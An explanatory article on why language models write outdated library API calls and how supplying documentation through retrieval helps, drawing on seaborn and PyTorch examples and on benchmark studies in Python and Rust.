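# Outdated API calls in AI-generated code: what supplying library documentation fixes and where retrieval fails

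## Why models write outdated API calls, and how documentation is supplied to them

Outdated API calls are a common fault in code that language models write. The model writes a call that suits an earlier version of a software library, and in the version the programmer has installed, the call fails, gives a different result or triggers a warning. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for instance to plot charts or train neural networks. Its application programming interface (API) consists of the functions, classes and parameters through which a program uses it. Maintainers publish libraries in numbered versions, and from one version to the next they rename functions, drop parameters and change defaults. A language model learns only from code written before a fixed date, its knowledge cutoff. What it learned, its parametric knowledge, stays the same when the library changes.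 Developers can retrain or edit the model, but the usual remedy is to put current documentation into the prompt.

### One parameter in a plotting library

Seaborn is a Python library for statistical charts. Its function `violinplot` draws the distribution of a group of numbers as a smooth, violin-shaped outline, and the bandwidth sets how smooth the outline is. In seaborn's older reference page, a single parameter, `bw`, controls the bandwidth. Its default is `'scott'`, a standard rule for choosing a bandwidth from the data. Seaborn's release notes, *v0.13.0 (September 2023)* (2023), list `bw` as deprecated in favour of two parameters, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, which makes `violinplot` consistent with `kdeplot`, the library's function for plain density curves.

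Deprecating an API means advising programmers not to use it, usually while it still works and often with a warning that it will be removed. Seaborn's current reference page still lists `bw` in the function's signature, marked as deprecated. A breaking change makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently in a later one, and many deprecations end in one. For example, seaborn replaced its time-series function `tsplot` with `lineplot` and removed `tsplot` in *v0.10.0 (January 2020)* (2020).

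After a deprecation notice, an old API call can keep working for a long time or break immediately. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 pairs of deprecated and replacement APIs in 33 libraries and tested each old call against successive releases up to August 2025. For 68.6% of the pairs, the old call still ran after the deprecation notice. By the end of the observation period, however, in 753 of the 830 pairs the old definition had been removed from the source code, the old call had stopped working, or both. The two don't always happen together. SciPy 1.8.0, for example, removed a definition from its old location but kept the old call working through a compatibility hook.

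Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on *GitChameleon 2.0*, a benchmark of version-specific coding problems. One prompt named seaborn 0.13.0 and called for a function that draws a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. The model passed `bw=1.5`, and the benchmark's test rejected the solution with a message that `bw` should not appear.

Swapping in a new name would not quite have settled the matter either. A number passed as `bw_method` multiplies the standard deviation of the data, while a number passed as `bw_adjust` multiplies the bandwidth the rule produces. For a group of 100 points, Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.4 standard deviations, so `bw_adjust=1.5` yields about 0.6 standard deviations and `bw_method=1.5` yields 1.5, and the two violins look very different. A programmer or a model has to read what each parameter does to choose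 between them.

Misra and colleagues sort changes of this sort into four kinds, and seaborn's own history supplies an example of each.

| Kind of change | What differs between versions | Example from seaborn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed arguments | The name, order or set of a function's parameters | `bw` gives way to `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` in `violinplot` |
| Renamed function | The name a program has to call | `lineplot` takes the place of `tsplot` |
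| Changed behaviour | The result of the same call | Since 0.13.0, categorical plots use one main colour unless the caller assigns the `hue` variable |
| New feature | Something exists that did not exist before | `native_scale`, new in 0.13.0, keeps numeric categories on their own scale |

Argument changes are the most common kind in the benchmark and behaviour changes the rarest, though the categories are not sharply separated. seaborn has marked `distplot` for removal in version 0.14.0 and offers two replacements, `histplot` and `displot`, so a model that knows of the change still has to pick one. Behaviour changes are the hardest to notice, because the old code may run without errors or warnings. When the maintainers removed one of two routines for computing density estimates, seaborn's *v0.11.0 (September 2020)* (2020) warned that some plots might look different. New features don't break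 existing code, but a model may work around a function it has never seen, or call the function in a version that does not yet have it.

### Why old usage persists in a model

PyTorch, a neural network library, shows how outdated calls accumulate in public code. In August 2019 its maintainers deprecated `torch.gels`, a function for solving least-squares problems, in favour of `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. All three functions do much the same job, and code written for older versions remains public. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that model developers train on public repositories without filtering out deprecated calls. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only 22% of outdated calls are ever upgraded.

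A replacement also appears in little or no existing code when it is released. When seaborn 0.13.0 came out, practically every `violinplot` call that set a bandwidth used the old parameter, `bw`. A model generates code one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time by estimating what is likely to follow the text so far. That estimate doesn't directly depend on when a line in the training data was written, and a deprecation notice in a changelog doesn't affect it unless the model has learned to connect the notice to the outdated call.

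Models can write outdated API calls even when the newer calls are more common in public code. Wang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated APIs and their replacements in eight popular libraries, and found 9,022 functions that used the old form and 19,103 that used the new one. Models still often wrote the old form because the surrounding code led them to it.

Outdated calls can arise in two situations. In the first, the library version was released after the training cutoff, so the model has to read about the new API somewhere or guess. In the second, the model saw several versions during training and has to produce the call that fits the one in use. Its weights may contain the right call along with two or three wrong ones. Misra and colleagues built their benchmark around this second problem, using library versions from 2014 to 2023, which fall inside the training window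 of most of the models they tested. The `bw` error is therefore probably a failure to choose the right call, and stating the version number in the prompt did not prevent it.

Documentation has to supply all the new information about a library version released after the model's training cutoff, but a short reminder could in principle be enough for a version the model saw in training.

### How often older models did it

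Wang and colleagues took the 28,125 functions from their search and cut each one off just before the line with the API call. Seven models then wrote the next line, choosing the most probable token at each step. A program classified each completion by whether it called the deprecated API, its replacement, or neither. The deprecated-usage rate is the percentage of deprecated calls among completions that called either the deprecated API or its replacement.

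| Model | Completions that called either API (%) | Deprecated-usage rate in outdated functions (%) | Deprecated-usage rate in up-to-date functions (%) | Deprecated-usage rate overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 11.0 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| CodeGen-2B | 18.8 | 89.6 | 11.3 | 32.6 |
| CodeGen-6B | 22.7 | 90.0 | 11.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 11.0 | 69.7 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 9.3 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 34.4 |
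| CodeLlama-7B | 23.4 | 86.9 | 12.1 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 85.7 | 17.8 | 37.4 |

The main result is the gap between the two middle columns. In functions that people had written around an old API, the models used the old API 70% to 90% of the time. In functions written around the replacement, they used the old one 9% to 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two names in the six models whose probabilities they could read. The old name was the more probable continuation in outdated functions, and the new name was more probable in up-to-date ones. This is awkward for anyone maintaining an old codebase, because the surrounding code makes the model more likely to use the old API.

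The type of change mattered too. The deprecated-usage rate ran from about 50% to 70% for PyTorch but stayed around or below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn. Wang and colleagues attribute high rates to simple relocations such as `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which keep the parameters and surrounding code the same, so a model has no way to tell the two apart. This explanation fits PyTorch well but fits seaborn badly, because seaborn's rate still reached 20% to 60% although its old and new contexts had little in common. With eight libraries, and only three seaborn pairs, the pattern is suggestive at most. If it holds, it applies to many APIs, since He and Xiao found that most deprecated APIs and their replacements take the same parameters.

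The overall rates of 25% to 37% are less alarming than they look in this test, because most completions called neither API. Deprecated calls made up 3% to 8% of all completions. The overall rates also depend on the mix of prompts, which included two up-to-date functions for every outdated one. The functions came from public repositories, so the models may have trained on some of them, which would favour whichever call the original author had used. All seven models date from early 2024 or before and are far weaker than current ones, so their rates don't show how often a model errs today. The mechanism is a better guide to current models, and Misra and colleagues still found version errors in the leading models of 2025.

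### From documentation to prompt

The standard way to supply documentation is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for material on the task and adds the top results to the prompt before the model answers.

1. A developer gathers the documentation for the installed version and splits it into pieces, often one per function. The pages for `violinplot` and `kdeplot` become separate documents, and so perhaps does each entry in the release notes.
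2. An indexing program prepares the pieces for search. It records which words each document contains, or it uses a neural network to turn each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system forms a query. Usually this is just the programmer's request, here a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5.
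4. The retriever, the component that ranks documents by relevance, scores every document against the query. BM25, the classic method, counts shared words, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. An embedding retriever compares the query's vector with each document's vector, typically by the angle between them.
5. The system copies the top *k* documents into the prompt, next to the request. Common values of *k* run from one to ten.
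6. The model, in this role the generator, writes the code.

An early form of this pipeline for code came from Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *DocPrompting*. Earlier systems had retrieved example code. Zhou and colleagues retrieved manuals, on the argument that a new library normally ships with documentation long before anyone has published examples of its use. A developer can also add pages to the pool at any time without retraining the model. They wrote the procedure as a product of two probabilities:

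$$P(\text{code} \mid \text{request}, \text{pool}) \approx P(\text{top } k \mid \text{request}, \text{pool}) \times P(\text{code} \mid \text{request}, \text{top } k)$$

The pool is the whole collection of documentation, and "top *k*" means the *k* documents with the highest scores. The first factor on the right concerns the search, and the second concerns the writing. If either is small, the product is small, so a bad result can mean that the retriever missed the page or that the model misused it. One often cannot tell which from the finished code alone.

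Their experiments already show both failures. One test set used Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and a pool of 35,763 documents, one per function. Every test question needed at least one function that did not occur in the training set. Without documents, the model CodeT5 produced 9.0% of those unseen functions. It produced 18.3% with ten retrieved documents and 63.9% when the researchers gave it the correct documents without a search, which is the exact-document condition. The difference between the last two figures measures what the search lost.

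Codex, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, gained almost nothing from retrieved documents. Its code included 39.5% of the needed functions without them, 39.9% with them, and 57.8% when it was given the correct documents. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Codex had seen the test material in training, and also that a strong generator needs an equally strong retriever. The gains in working code were modest. On the 100 questions that had tests, CodeT5's chance of passing in a single attempt rose by 2.85 percentage points from a base of about 5.5%, a relative gain of 52%.

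Retrieval success depended largely on how people phrased the request. For shell commands, BM25 found about 60% of the relevant documentation within its top ten results. For the Python questions, it found under 10%, while an embedding retriever the researchers trained for the task found 56%. The shell requests shared words with the manuals because they were written by people describing existing commands and manuals. The Python questions came from Stack Overflow users, who described what they wanted in their own words.

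A worse kind of error came from a page that looked right. One request was to save a table to a file without its column names, which pandas does with `df.to_csv` and `header=False`. The retriever returned the page for `df.to_csv` and also the page for `df.read_csv`, which reads a table from a file and has a `skiprows` parameter. CodeT5 called `df.to_csv` with `skiprows=1`. A retrieved document that resembles the right one but describes something else is called a distractor. Library documentation contains many distractors because maintainers give related functions related names.

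Newer systems often search more than once. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a survey by Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), contrasts systems that search once and then answer with systems in which the state of the work triggers further searches. Coding agents take this furthest. These are models that work in steps with tools such as a terminal, file search and web search, and their own output determines what they look up and when.

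### Scoring the search

Suppose the pool contains two documents relevant to the violin plot request: the `violinplot` reference page and the release-note entry announcing the retirement of `bw`. A retriever with *k* = 3 returns the pages for `kdeplot`, `violinplot` and `boxenplot`, in that order.

Precision at 3 is the share of the three retrieved documents that are relevant. One of them is, so precision is 1/3. Recall at 3 is the share of all relevant documents that the retriever found. It found one of two, so recall is 1/2. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, which is second here, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages the reciprocal rank over all queries. If a second query had a relevant document in first place, the MRR over the two queries would be (1/2 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

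With two relevant documents and three retrieved, precision cannot exceed 2/3 even for a perfect retriever, so a score that looks low may be close to the maximum. Reciprocal rank ignores everything after the first relevant document, so it would be the same if the release note had come third. All three measures depend on someone's judgment of which documents are relevant. In this example the `kdeplot` page counts as irrelevant, yet it describes parameters with the same names, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and a model might well write the correct call after reading it.

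### Scoring the code

The simplest way to grade generated code is string matching, in which a program checks whether the expected API name occurs in the code. Wang and colleagues resolved abbreviations and import aliases before matching, but their method would still have counted a completion that called `torch.linalg.lstsq` with nonsensical arguments as up to date. Matching can also penalize a correct solution that takes a different approach and never uses the expected name. For that reason, Misra and colleagues report their matching score, the API hit rate, only as a secondary measure.

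Running the code is a stricter check, because it exposes misspelt parameters, missing functions and wrong argument types. Some studies report both an adoption rate, the share of outputs that use the updated API, and an executable rate, the share of those outputs that run without error. But code that runs can still be outdated. The `bw=1.5` call uses a parameter that seaborn 0.13.0 still accepts, and He and Xiao's figures suggest that old calls often keep working for a while after they are deprecated. Running the code also does not reveal some changes in behaviour, such as when a chart that relied on the old default colours appears in the wrong ones.

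Tests are more demanding because they run the code in the required version and compare its behavior with what the problem requires. The success rate is the share of problems whose code passes. A test can also forbid an old form outright. The violin plot test did this through the benchmark's own assertion, so it was stricter than the library. That seems fair for a problem about using the new interface, though a programmer who only wanted the chart might have been content with a warning.

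The strictest version keeps the tests hidden from the model. This matters most with self-debugging, in which a system runs the generated code, shows the model the error and lets it try again. Misra and colleagues wrote one short visible test per problem for that feedback and graded the code on a separate, broader set of hidden tests. After self-debugging, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates widened for every model they analysed, because some repairs passed the visible test but failed hidden ones.

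## Experiments that put the right documentation in the prompt

The exact-document condition involves no search, so any remaining failure is the model's failure to use the page. Zhou and colleagues mostly checked whether the right function names appeared in the output. Later experiments run the code and use library updates released after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the model has to learn about the change from the prompt.

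### 270 updates and eleven models

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected the release notes of eight Python libraries since December 2023, used GPT-5 mini to extract the API changes, and checked the list by hand. Of the 270 updates they kept, 45 deprecated or removed an API for which the maintainers recommended a replacement, 128 changed an API's name, parameters or return type, and 97 added new APIs. SciPy, a scientific computing library, accounts for 118 of the updates and NumPy for 44, so the results may not apply to other kinds of libraries, such as web frameworks.

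The researchers chose GPT-4o mini and ten open models, all with knowledge cutoffs before December 2023. The open models were three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three sizes of CodeLlama, and four Qwen models retrained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

For each update, the researchers asked the model for a short, self-contained example of how to use the updated API correctly. One version of the prompt contained only an update note of a sentence or two, such as a note that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and that programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly. The other version added the API's full documentation, including its signature, parameter descriptions and usage notes. Both versions included the change, which made the task easier than ordinary programming, where nobody mentions that a function has changed.

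The researchers then used GPT-5 mini to check whether each snippet contained at least some attempt to use the updated API, which gave the adoption rate. To get the executable rate, they ran the snippets that passed in an environment with the exact library version that introduced the change. With the note alone, the adoption rate averaged 74.64% and the executable rate 42.55%. With documentation, they rose to 92.87% and 66.36%.

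Two people labelled 1,000 of the snippets by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 91.4%, so an adoption rate of 93% could be off by several points. Running the code doesn't depend on a judge, but the researchers had no tests to check whether the output was right.

### How much of the code ran

Ashik and colleagues calculated the executable rate only over snippets that adopted the update, because a snippet that ignores the update can still run by calling an unrelated function. The drawback is that the rates with and without documentation describe different sets of snippets. With the note alone, CodeLlama-7B used the recommended replacement in 9 of the 45 deprecation cases, and 1 of those 9 snippets ran. With documentation, it used the replacement in 39 cases, and 26 ran. Its executable rate rose from 11% to 67%, but a programmer would care more about how many of the 45 requests ended in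 running code that used the replacement, which rose from 1 to 26.

The experiment tested eleven models on 270 updates, which makes 2,970 snippets for each version of the prompt. The paper's counts of running snippets for each model add up to about 34% that adopted the update and ran with the note alone, and about 58% with documentation.

| Kind of update | All models, note alone | All models, note and documentation | GPT-4o mini, note alone | GPT-4o mini, note and documentation |
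|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 152 of 495 (31%) | 362 of 495 (73%) | 25 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Modification | 499 of 1,408 (35%) | 699 of 1,408 (50%) | 94 of 128 | 87 of 128 |
| Addition | 350 of 1,067 (33%) | 651 of 1,067 (61%) | 34 of 97 | 68 of 97 |
| Total | 1,001 of 2,970 (34%) | 1,712 of 2,970 (58%) | 153 of 270 | 195 of 270 |

Multiplying the published averages gives slightly different totals, 32% and 62%, because the averages weight the three kinds of update equally, although there are almost three times as many modifications as deprecations. Some of the published counts also disagree. For CodeLlama-34B on modifications with documentation, the adoption rate implies 118 adopting snippets, but the executable rate is based on 101. For the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model on additions, the two numbers are 80 and 60. Even if all the missing snippets had run, the 58% total would rise by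 less than two points.

GPT-4o mini did best of the eleven models. With documentation, its running snippets rose from 153 to 195 of 270 (57% to 72%). Documentation doubled its successes on new APIs and raised them to 40 of 45 on deprecations. On modifications, its successes fell from 94 to 87 of 128, even though it adopted the change slightly more often (124 times instead of 121). The drop of seven may be due to chance. A full list of parameters may also lead a model to write longer calls, which have more places to go wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

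Documentation made more difference than model size. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, produced 73 snippets that ran from the notes and 167 with documentation, which is more than GPT-4o mini produced from the notes alone. The 33-billion-parameter version went from 114 to 187, so its lead over the small model with documentation was only 20 snippets. However, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model produced only 87 even with everything in the prompt.

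### Why small modifications are the hardest

Documentation helped least with modified functions. It raised the share of snippets that ran by 14 percentage points, against 42 for deprecations and 28 for additions, and only half of the modification snippets ran. With the note alone, modifications were the easiest case by a small margin, as one might expect, since the model has already seen most of the function in training. An odd result from CodeLlama-13B lowers the figure for modifications: it fell from 44 running snippets to 17 when it received the documentation. Without that model the share would be 53%, still the lowest of the three.

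What the model needs from the documentation depends on the kind of update. For a new API, the note gives little more than a name, and the model has to guess the interface. The documentation supplies nearly all of it. For a deprecation, the model has to replace one function with another, often one already in its training data. Ashik and colleagues count 27 of the 45 cases as involving APIs from before December 2023. A modified function keeps its name while a parameter changes or moves, so the model saw that name repeatedly with the old arguments in training and sees the new argument only in the prompt.

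Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. The output can follow either. Wang and colleagues had already found that code written around an old API made models write the old call. The name of a modified function may have the same effect by itself.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) set up such conflicts. They gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, standard Python exercises and recorded which functions and operators each solution used. Then they posed the same exercises again, stating that one of those functions or operators was deprecated and, in some prompts, naming a replacement. All three models mostly kept using the old function or operator, though the two larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest. Naming a replacement did not help. Code that switched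 to the named function was less often correct than code that only had to avoid the old one, and the largest model often put both functions into the same program.

This experiment probably overstates the problem. The deprecations were fictional, and it is hard to believe that Python has deprecated one of its operators. Deprecated functions usually still run, so a model that keeps using one isn't obviously making a mistake. The models were also tiny. Bae and colleagues made a more useful comparison outside programming, using prompts with false statements about capital cities and Olympic winners. The models mostly kept to the answer they had learned about capitals, but mostly repeated the prompt's false answer about Olympic winners, which come up far less often in training data. If code works the same way, the old usage will be hardest to displace for the functions programmers call most.

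Models can also follow the prompt too readily. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 facts in medicine, law, software and platform policy that had changed, each with an official source for the old answer and the new one. They counted how often models answered a question correctly without a document but incorrectly after reading the outdated one. The four open models they tested across all four fields followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. When told to follow an outdated one, these models switched to a wrong answer on 17% to 91% of the questions they had answered correctly without a document. Software was the least affected field, at 17% to 35%. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 such medical questions when given one outdated document per question.

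So when the answer is a sentence, models usually follow the document they are given, even a wrong one. The models in Ashik and colleagues' experiment therefore probably did not just favor their training over the prompt. Writing code takes many small choices, most of which a model makes from patterns learned in training, and the documentation has to influence each choice that the library update changed. Ahmed and colleagues' result also means that documentation for the wrong version can do harm. Dating the document did little to prevent this. In a separate test, the researchers kept the same old document and changed only the date of the question, and the models' answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger models switched their answers almost every time.

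### What a page has to contain

Documentation mixes signatures, prose, examples and sometimes source code, and *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what each part contributes. In each task, a model fills a gap in a working program using an API that one of 20 Python libraries added or changed after December 2023. A solution passes only if it runs and calls the API the same way the reference solution does. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the benchmark kept 1,670 tasks that the model had failed three times in a row without help and that a stronger model could solve with the full information. The main model's score without help is therefore close to zero by design, and any failure with the full information is a failure to use it.

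The tasks that the model solved depended heavily on the part it received:

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Prose description of how the API works | 3.2 |
| Name, signature and parameter descriptions | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Examples, name, signature and parameters | 69.5 |
| All of the above | 71.4 |

For new APIs, adding the signature to a prompt that already contained examples raised the score only from 68.5% to 69.1%. For APIs whose signature had changed, it raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%. The signature helped more with changed APIs in all six models the researchers tried. This fits the fact that an example helps with a change only if it uses the part that changed. A sample `violinplot` call that doesn't set the bandwidth, for instance, looks the same in old and new versions of seaborn.

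One weakness of the ranking is that the examples may have been unusually helpful, because a language model wrote them and the researchers had them on hand when they generated the tasks. When the researchers repeated the test with fresh examples, the scores fell but the ranking held. Even with everything supplied, the model failed 29% of tasks that a stronger model had solved from the same information.

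### How models fail with the page in front of them

Ashik and colleagues also examined the failures in their best setup, which gave the models the documentation and had them reason step by step and check their own code. The reasoning and checking raised the executable rate by another 11 points. Of the 2,970 snippets from this setup, 195 still did not adopt the update, and 781 adopted it but failed to run. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to categorize each failure, and its labels matched their own in 45 of 50 cases.

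Of the 195 snippets that did not adopt the update, 82 (42%) omitted it entirely, as if the prompt had not mentioned the change. Another 16% used only the old API, and 12% mixed old and new calls. Most of the rest either called something unrelated to the update or invented a function.

The faults varied with the kind of update. Judging from the adoption rates, 173 of the 195 cases were modifications, 19 were additions and 3 were deprecations. For modifications, the model typically called the right function but left out the changed parameter. For additions, it invented a plausible but nonexistent function in 63% of cases, even though the prompt named the real one.

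One of the omissions involved `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in version 2.0.0 in June 2024. It returns the distinct values in an array, as the older `numpy.unique` also does. When asked for an example of the new function, GPT-4o mini called the old one and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The code runs and prints the right values, so the adoption rate counts some harmless code as failure. If the old function had been removed, the same substitution would have made the code fail.

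The 781 snippets that adopted the update but did not run had other problems:

- In 26.6% the model passed wrong parameters. It made up parameters, left out required ones or gave them the wrong type.
- In 16% it called the right function but assumed something false about what the function does, such as the type of object it returns.
- In about 10% it used the API in an unsuitable context or skipped a necessary setup step.
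- In 47.9% the error had nothing to do with the update. Many of these were syntax errors.

In one example, GPT-4o mini passed a wrong value to `scipy.integrate.cubature`, a SciPy function for numerical integration. It chose the right function and the right parameter, `rule`, which selects the method by name, but wrote `rule='genz-malek'`, which SciPy doesn't accept. The documentation spells the name `'genz-malik'`, so the model seems to have copied it with one letter wrong. No retriever could have prevented this error, but running the code exposes it at once.

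The unrelated errors matter most for judging newer models, because they are ordinary programming mistakes and better models make fewer of them. If all 374 snippets with these errors had run, about 80% of all snippets would have succeeded instead of 67%. That figure is optimistic because some would have failed on the next error, but it suggests that much of the remaining gap in this experiment came from weak programming rather than the conflict between old and new APIs.

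Larger models still make errors with the API itself, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested models on 187 tasks for `numba-cuda`, a recent library for running Python code on graphics processors. Their prompt contained the signature of every API the task required and a description of what it does. Llama-3.1-70B solved 44.2% of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 35.9% without documentation. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, rose from 30.0% to 39.0%. The scores without documentation are fairly high because models can solve some tasks in plain code, without the library.

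The researchers show two failures by a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on `ndonnx`, a library for array computations. The specification of `ndonnx.multiply` required at least one input to be an `ndonnx` array, and the prompt included the function that converts ordinary arrays. The model skipped the conversion, and the call failed. The specification of `ndonnx.where` listed three arguments (a condition and two values to choose between), but the model passed only the condition. These prompts contained no usage examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, interface information without examples was also much less effective, so examples might have prevented such errors.

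### New APIs in Rust

All the experiments described so far use Python. Rust, a language for fast, memory-safe programs, is harder in one respect because a new version appears about every six weeks. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) collected 588 API changes from Rust versions 1.71.0 to 1.84.0, released between July 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 380 are from the standard library and 208 are from 15 popular third-party packages, called crates.

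The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 turn each change into a programming task. The task description must not mention the API, so a model has to work out that it needs the new function unless the prompt supplies it. A test program checks that the solution uses the required API and gives correct results on an average of about four test cases. This is stricter than Ashik and colleagues' test, which only checked whether the code ran. The weak point is that a language model wrote the tasks, the reference solutions and the tests. The researchers discarded 96 of the 684 initial tasks because the test programs failed.

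One task in the benchmark involves `first_chunk_mut`, a method that Rust 1.77.0 made officially available in March 2024. It returns a reference to the first few elements of a list as a fixed-size array. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff, first solved the task in an older style. That code worked, but it was longer and bypassed the checks that provide memory safety, the main reason for using Rust. When told about the new method, the model used it.

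With API information in the prompt, the ten models solved between 40.5% (Grok-3) and 65.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of all 588 tasks. They averaged 65.8% on newly stabilised functions, 58.2% on changed signatures, and 40.4% on deprecations, which make up only about 4% of the tasks. They did worst, at 38.0%, on changes in behaviour that leave the signature as it was. Ashik and colleagues' experiment could hardly have caught errors from such changes, because it did not test the output.

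The researchers also ran five of the models with and without API information on two groups of tasks. The first had 204 tasks on changes from July to October 2023, before or close to the models' cutoffs, and the second had 220 tasks on changes that came after all of the cutoffs. The information raised the average from 56.1% to 70.9% on the older changes and from 32.5% to 41.4% on the newer ones, so it helped less where the models needed it most. Liang and colleagues suggest that a model applies information more reliably to APIs it has met in training. But the two groups contain different tasks, and the later ones may just be harder.

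A second comparison is more favourable. The researchers report that, on APIs released after the cutoff, five models scored 34.9% with no information about the APIs, 48.4% when a retriever searched the researchers' collection of API changes, and 57.7% when given the right information directly. The last figure can't be correct as described, because for each model it is identical to the score on the whole benchmark, which includes all the older changes. For the three models that appear in both comparisons, the scores with direct information on unseen APIs were 41.4%, 42.7% and 46.4%. Retrieval did as well as that or better, which is odd if the retriever can at best find the same information. This may be noise, or it may be because GPT-4o mini summarised the retrieved results before passing them on. Documentation probably added about 9 to 14 points on unseen Rust APIs and left more than half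 of the tasks unsolved.

Models scored lower on changed APIs than on unchanged ones even when the prompt described both. A control test used 50 tasks on APIs stable since before 2023 and 50 on changed APIs. The average score was 72.2% on the stable APIs and 54.6% on the changed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in both groups, scored 84% and 62%.

### Models of 2026

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones. Most are open models with fewer than 100 billion weights. No published experiment appears to repeat Ashik and colleagues' design on the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), which tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. For the main tasks, the researchers took code from public repositories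 that fix the library at a specific version, removed one API call, and had the model fill it in.

What models know from training has improved. Across the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on APIs that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1% on those that had changed. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. The gap was widest for the most recent library versions. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores on PyTorch but left the gap unchanged.

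Adding a description of the missing function to the code raised the share of correct calls by 10 to 20 percentage points in every model family. Adding the library version as well made no difference, just as naming seaborn 0.13.0 had not stopped gpt-4o-mini from writing `bw=1.5`. The gain is weaker evidence for documentation than it looks, because the researchers had removed the function's name from the description, so it was not a normal documentation page. The description also showed the model what the programmer wanted to do, which may not be clear from the surrounding code, and some of the improvement must come from that.

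The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong parameters, the most common API error in Ashik and colleagues' failure analysis. Cipollone and colleagues scored these calls by comparing the function name with the original and did not run the code, so a call with the right name and an outdated argument counted as correct. When they asked models to write complete signatures from memory, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters belonged to a different version of the same function.

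## Experiments on little-used libraries

A model can also get an API call wrong because it has seen very little code that uses the library. Its knowledge of the library is then sparse rather than outdated, and the documentation has to supply nearly everything. Researchers therefore use little-used libraries as a stand-in for new ones. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2025), for example, GPT-4o wrote valid calls to rarely used APIs only 38.6% of the time without documentation and 47.9% of the time with it.

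*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment of this sort. It covers 1,017 functions and compares results with no documentation, with retrieved documentation and with the exact page.

### 1,017 functions, one line each

Chen and colleagues wanted libraries that models knew poorly but that had good documentation. That excluded private company code, which they couldn't obtain, and brand-new libraries, whose pages may still be changing. They started from two popular lists of Python libraries and kept those with more than 100 functions that had a worked example and gave results a program can print as text. They also required that fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import the library. For comparison, about 5.3 million files import Pandas, the standard Python library for tables of data. Four libraries remained:

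| Library | Purpose | GitHub files that import it | Functions tested | Average page length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | Tables of data | 42,800 | 330 | 206 |
| Ibis | One interface to many databases and table libraries | 14,800 | 330 | 140 |
| GeoPandas | Geographic data | 84,500 | 119 | 309 |
| Ivy | One interface to several machine-learning libraries | 30,500 | 238 | 279 |

The researchers made one task per function from an example in its documentation. The example for `ivy.add` prepares two arrays and adds them. They ran it to record its result, `ivy.array([5, 7, 9])`, and deleted the line that does the adding. The model received the lines before the deleted one and the result, with no written description of what the missing call should do, and had to write that call. It passed if the completed code produced the same output.

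The experiment covered four models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Each model attempted every task with no documentation, with the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, and in the exact-document condition.

### Success rates with and without documentation

The table gives the average success rate of the four models, with Pandas as the popular library for comparison.

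| Library | No documentation (%) | Top five pages (%) | Exact page (%) | Gain from five pages (points) | Gain from five pages (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18.5 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 40.6 | 220% |
| Ibis | 19.3 | 57.1 | 74.2 | 37.7 | 195% |
| GeoPandas | 21.6 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 189% |
| Ivy | 41.4 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 34.4 | 83% |
| Pandas | 56.3 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 23.8 | 42% |

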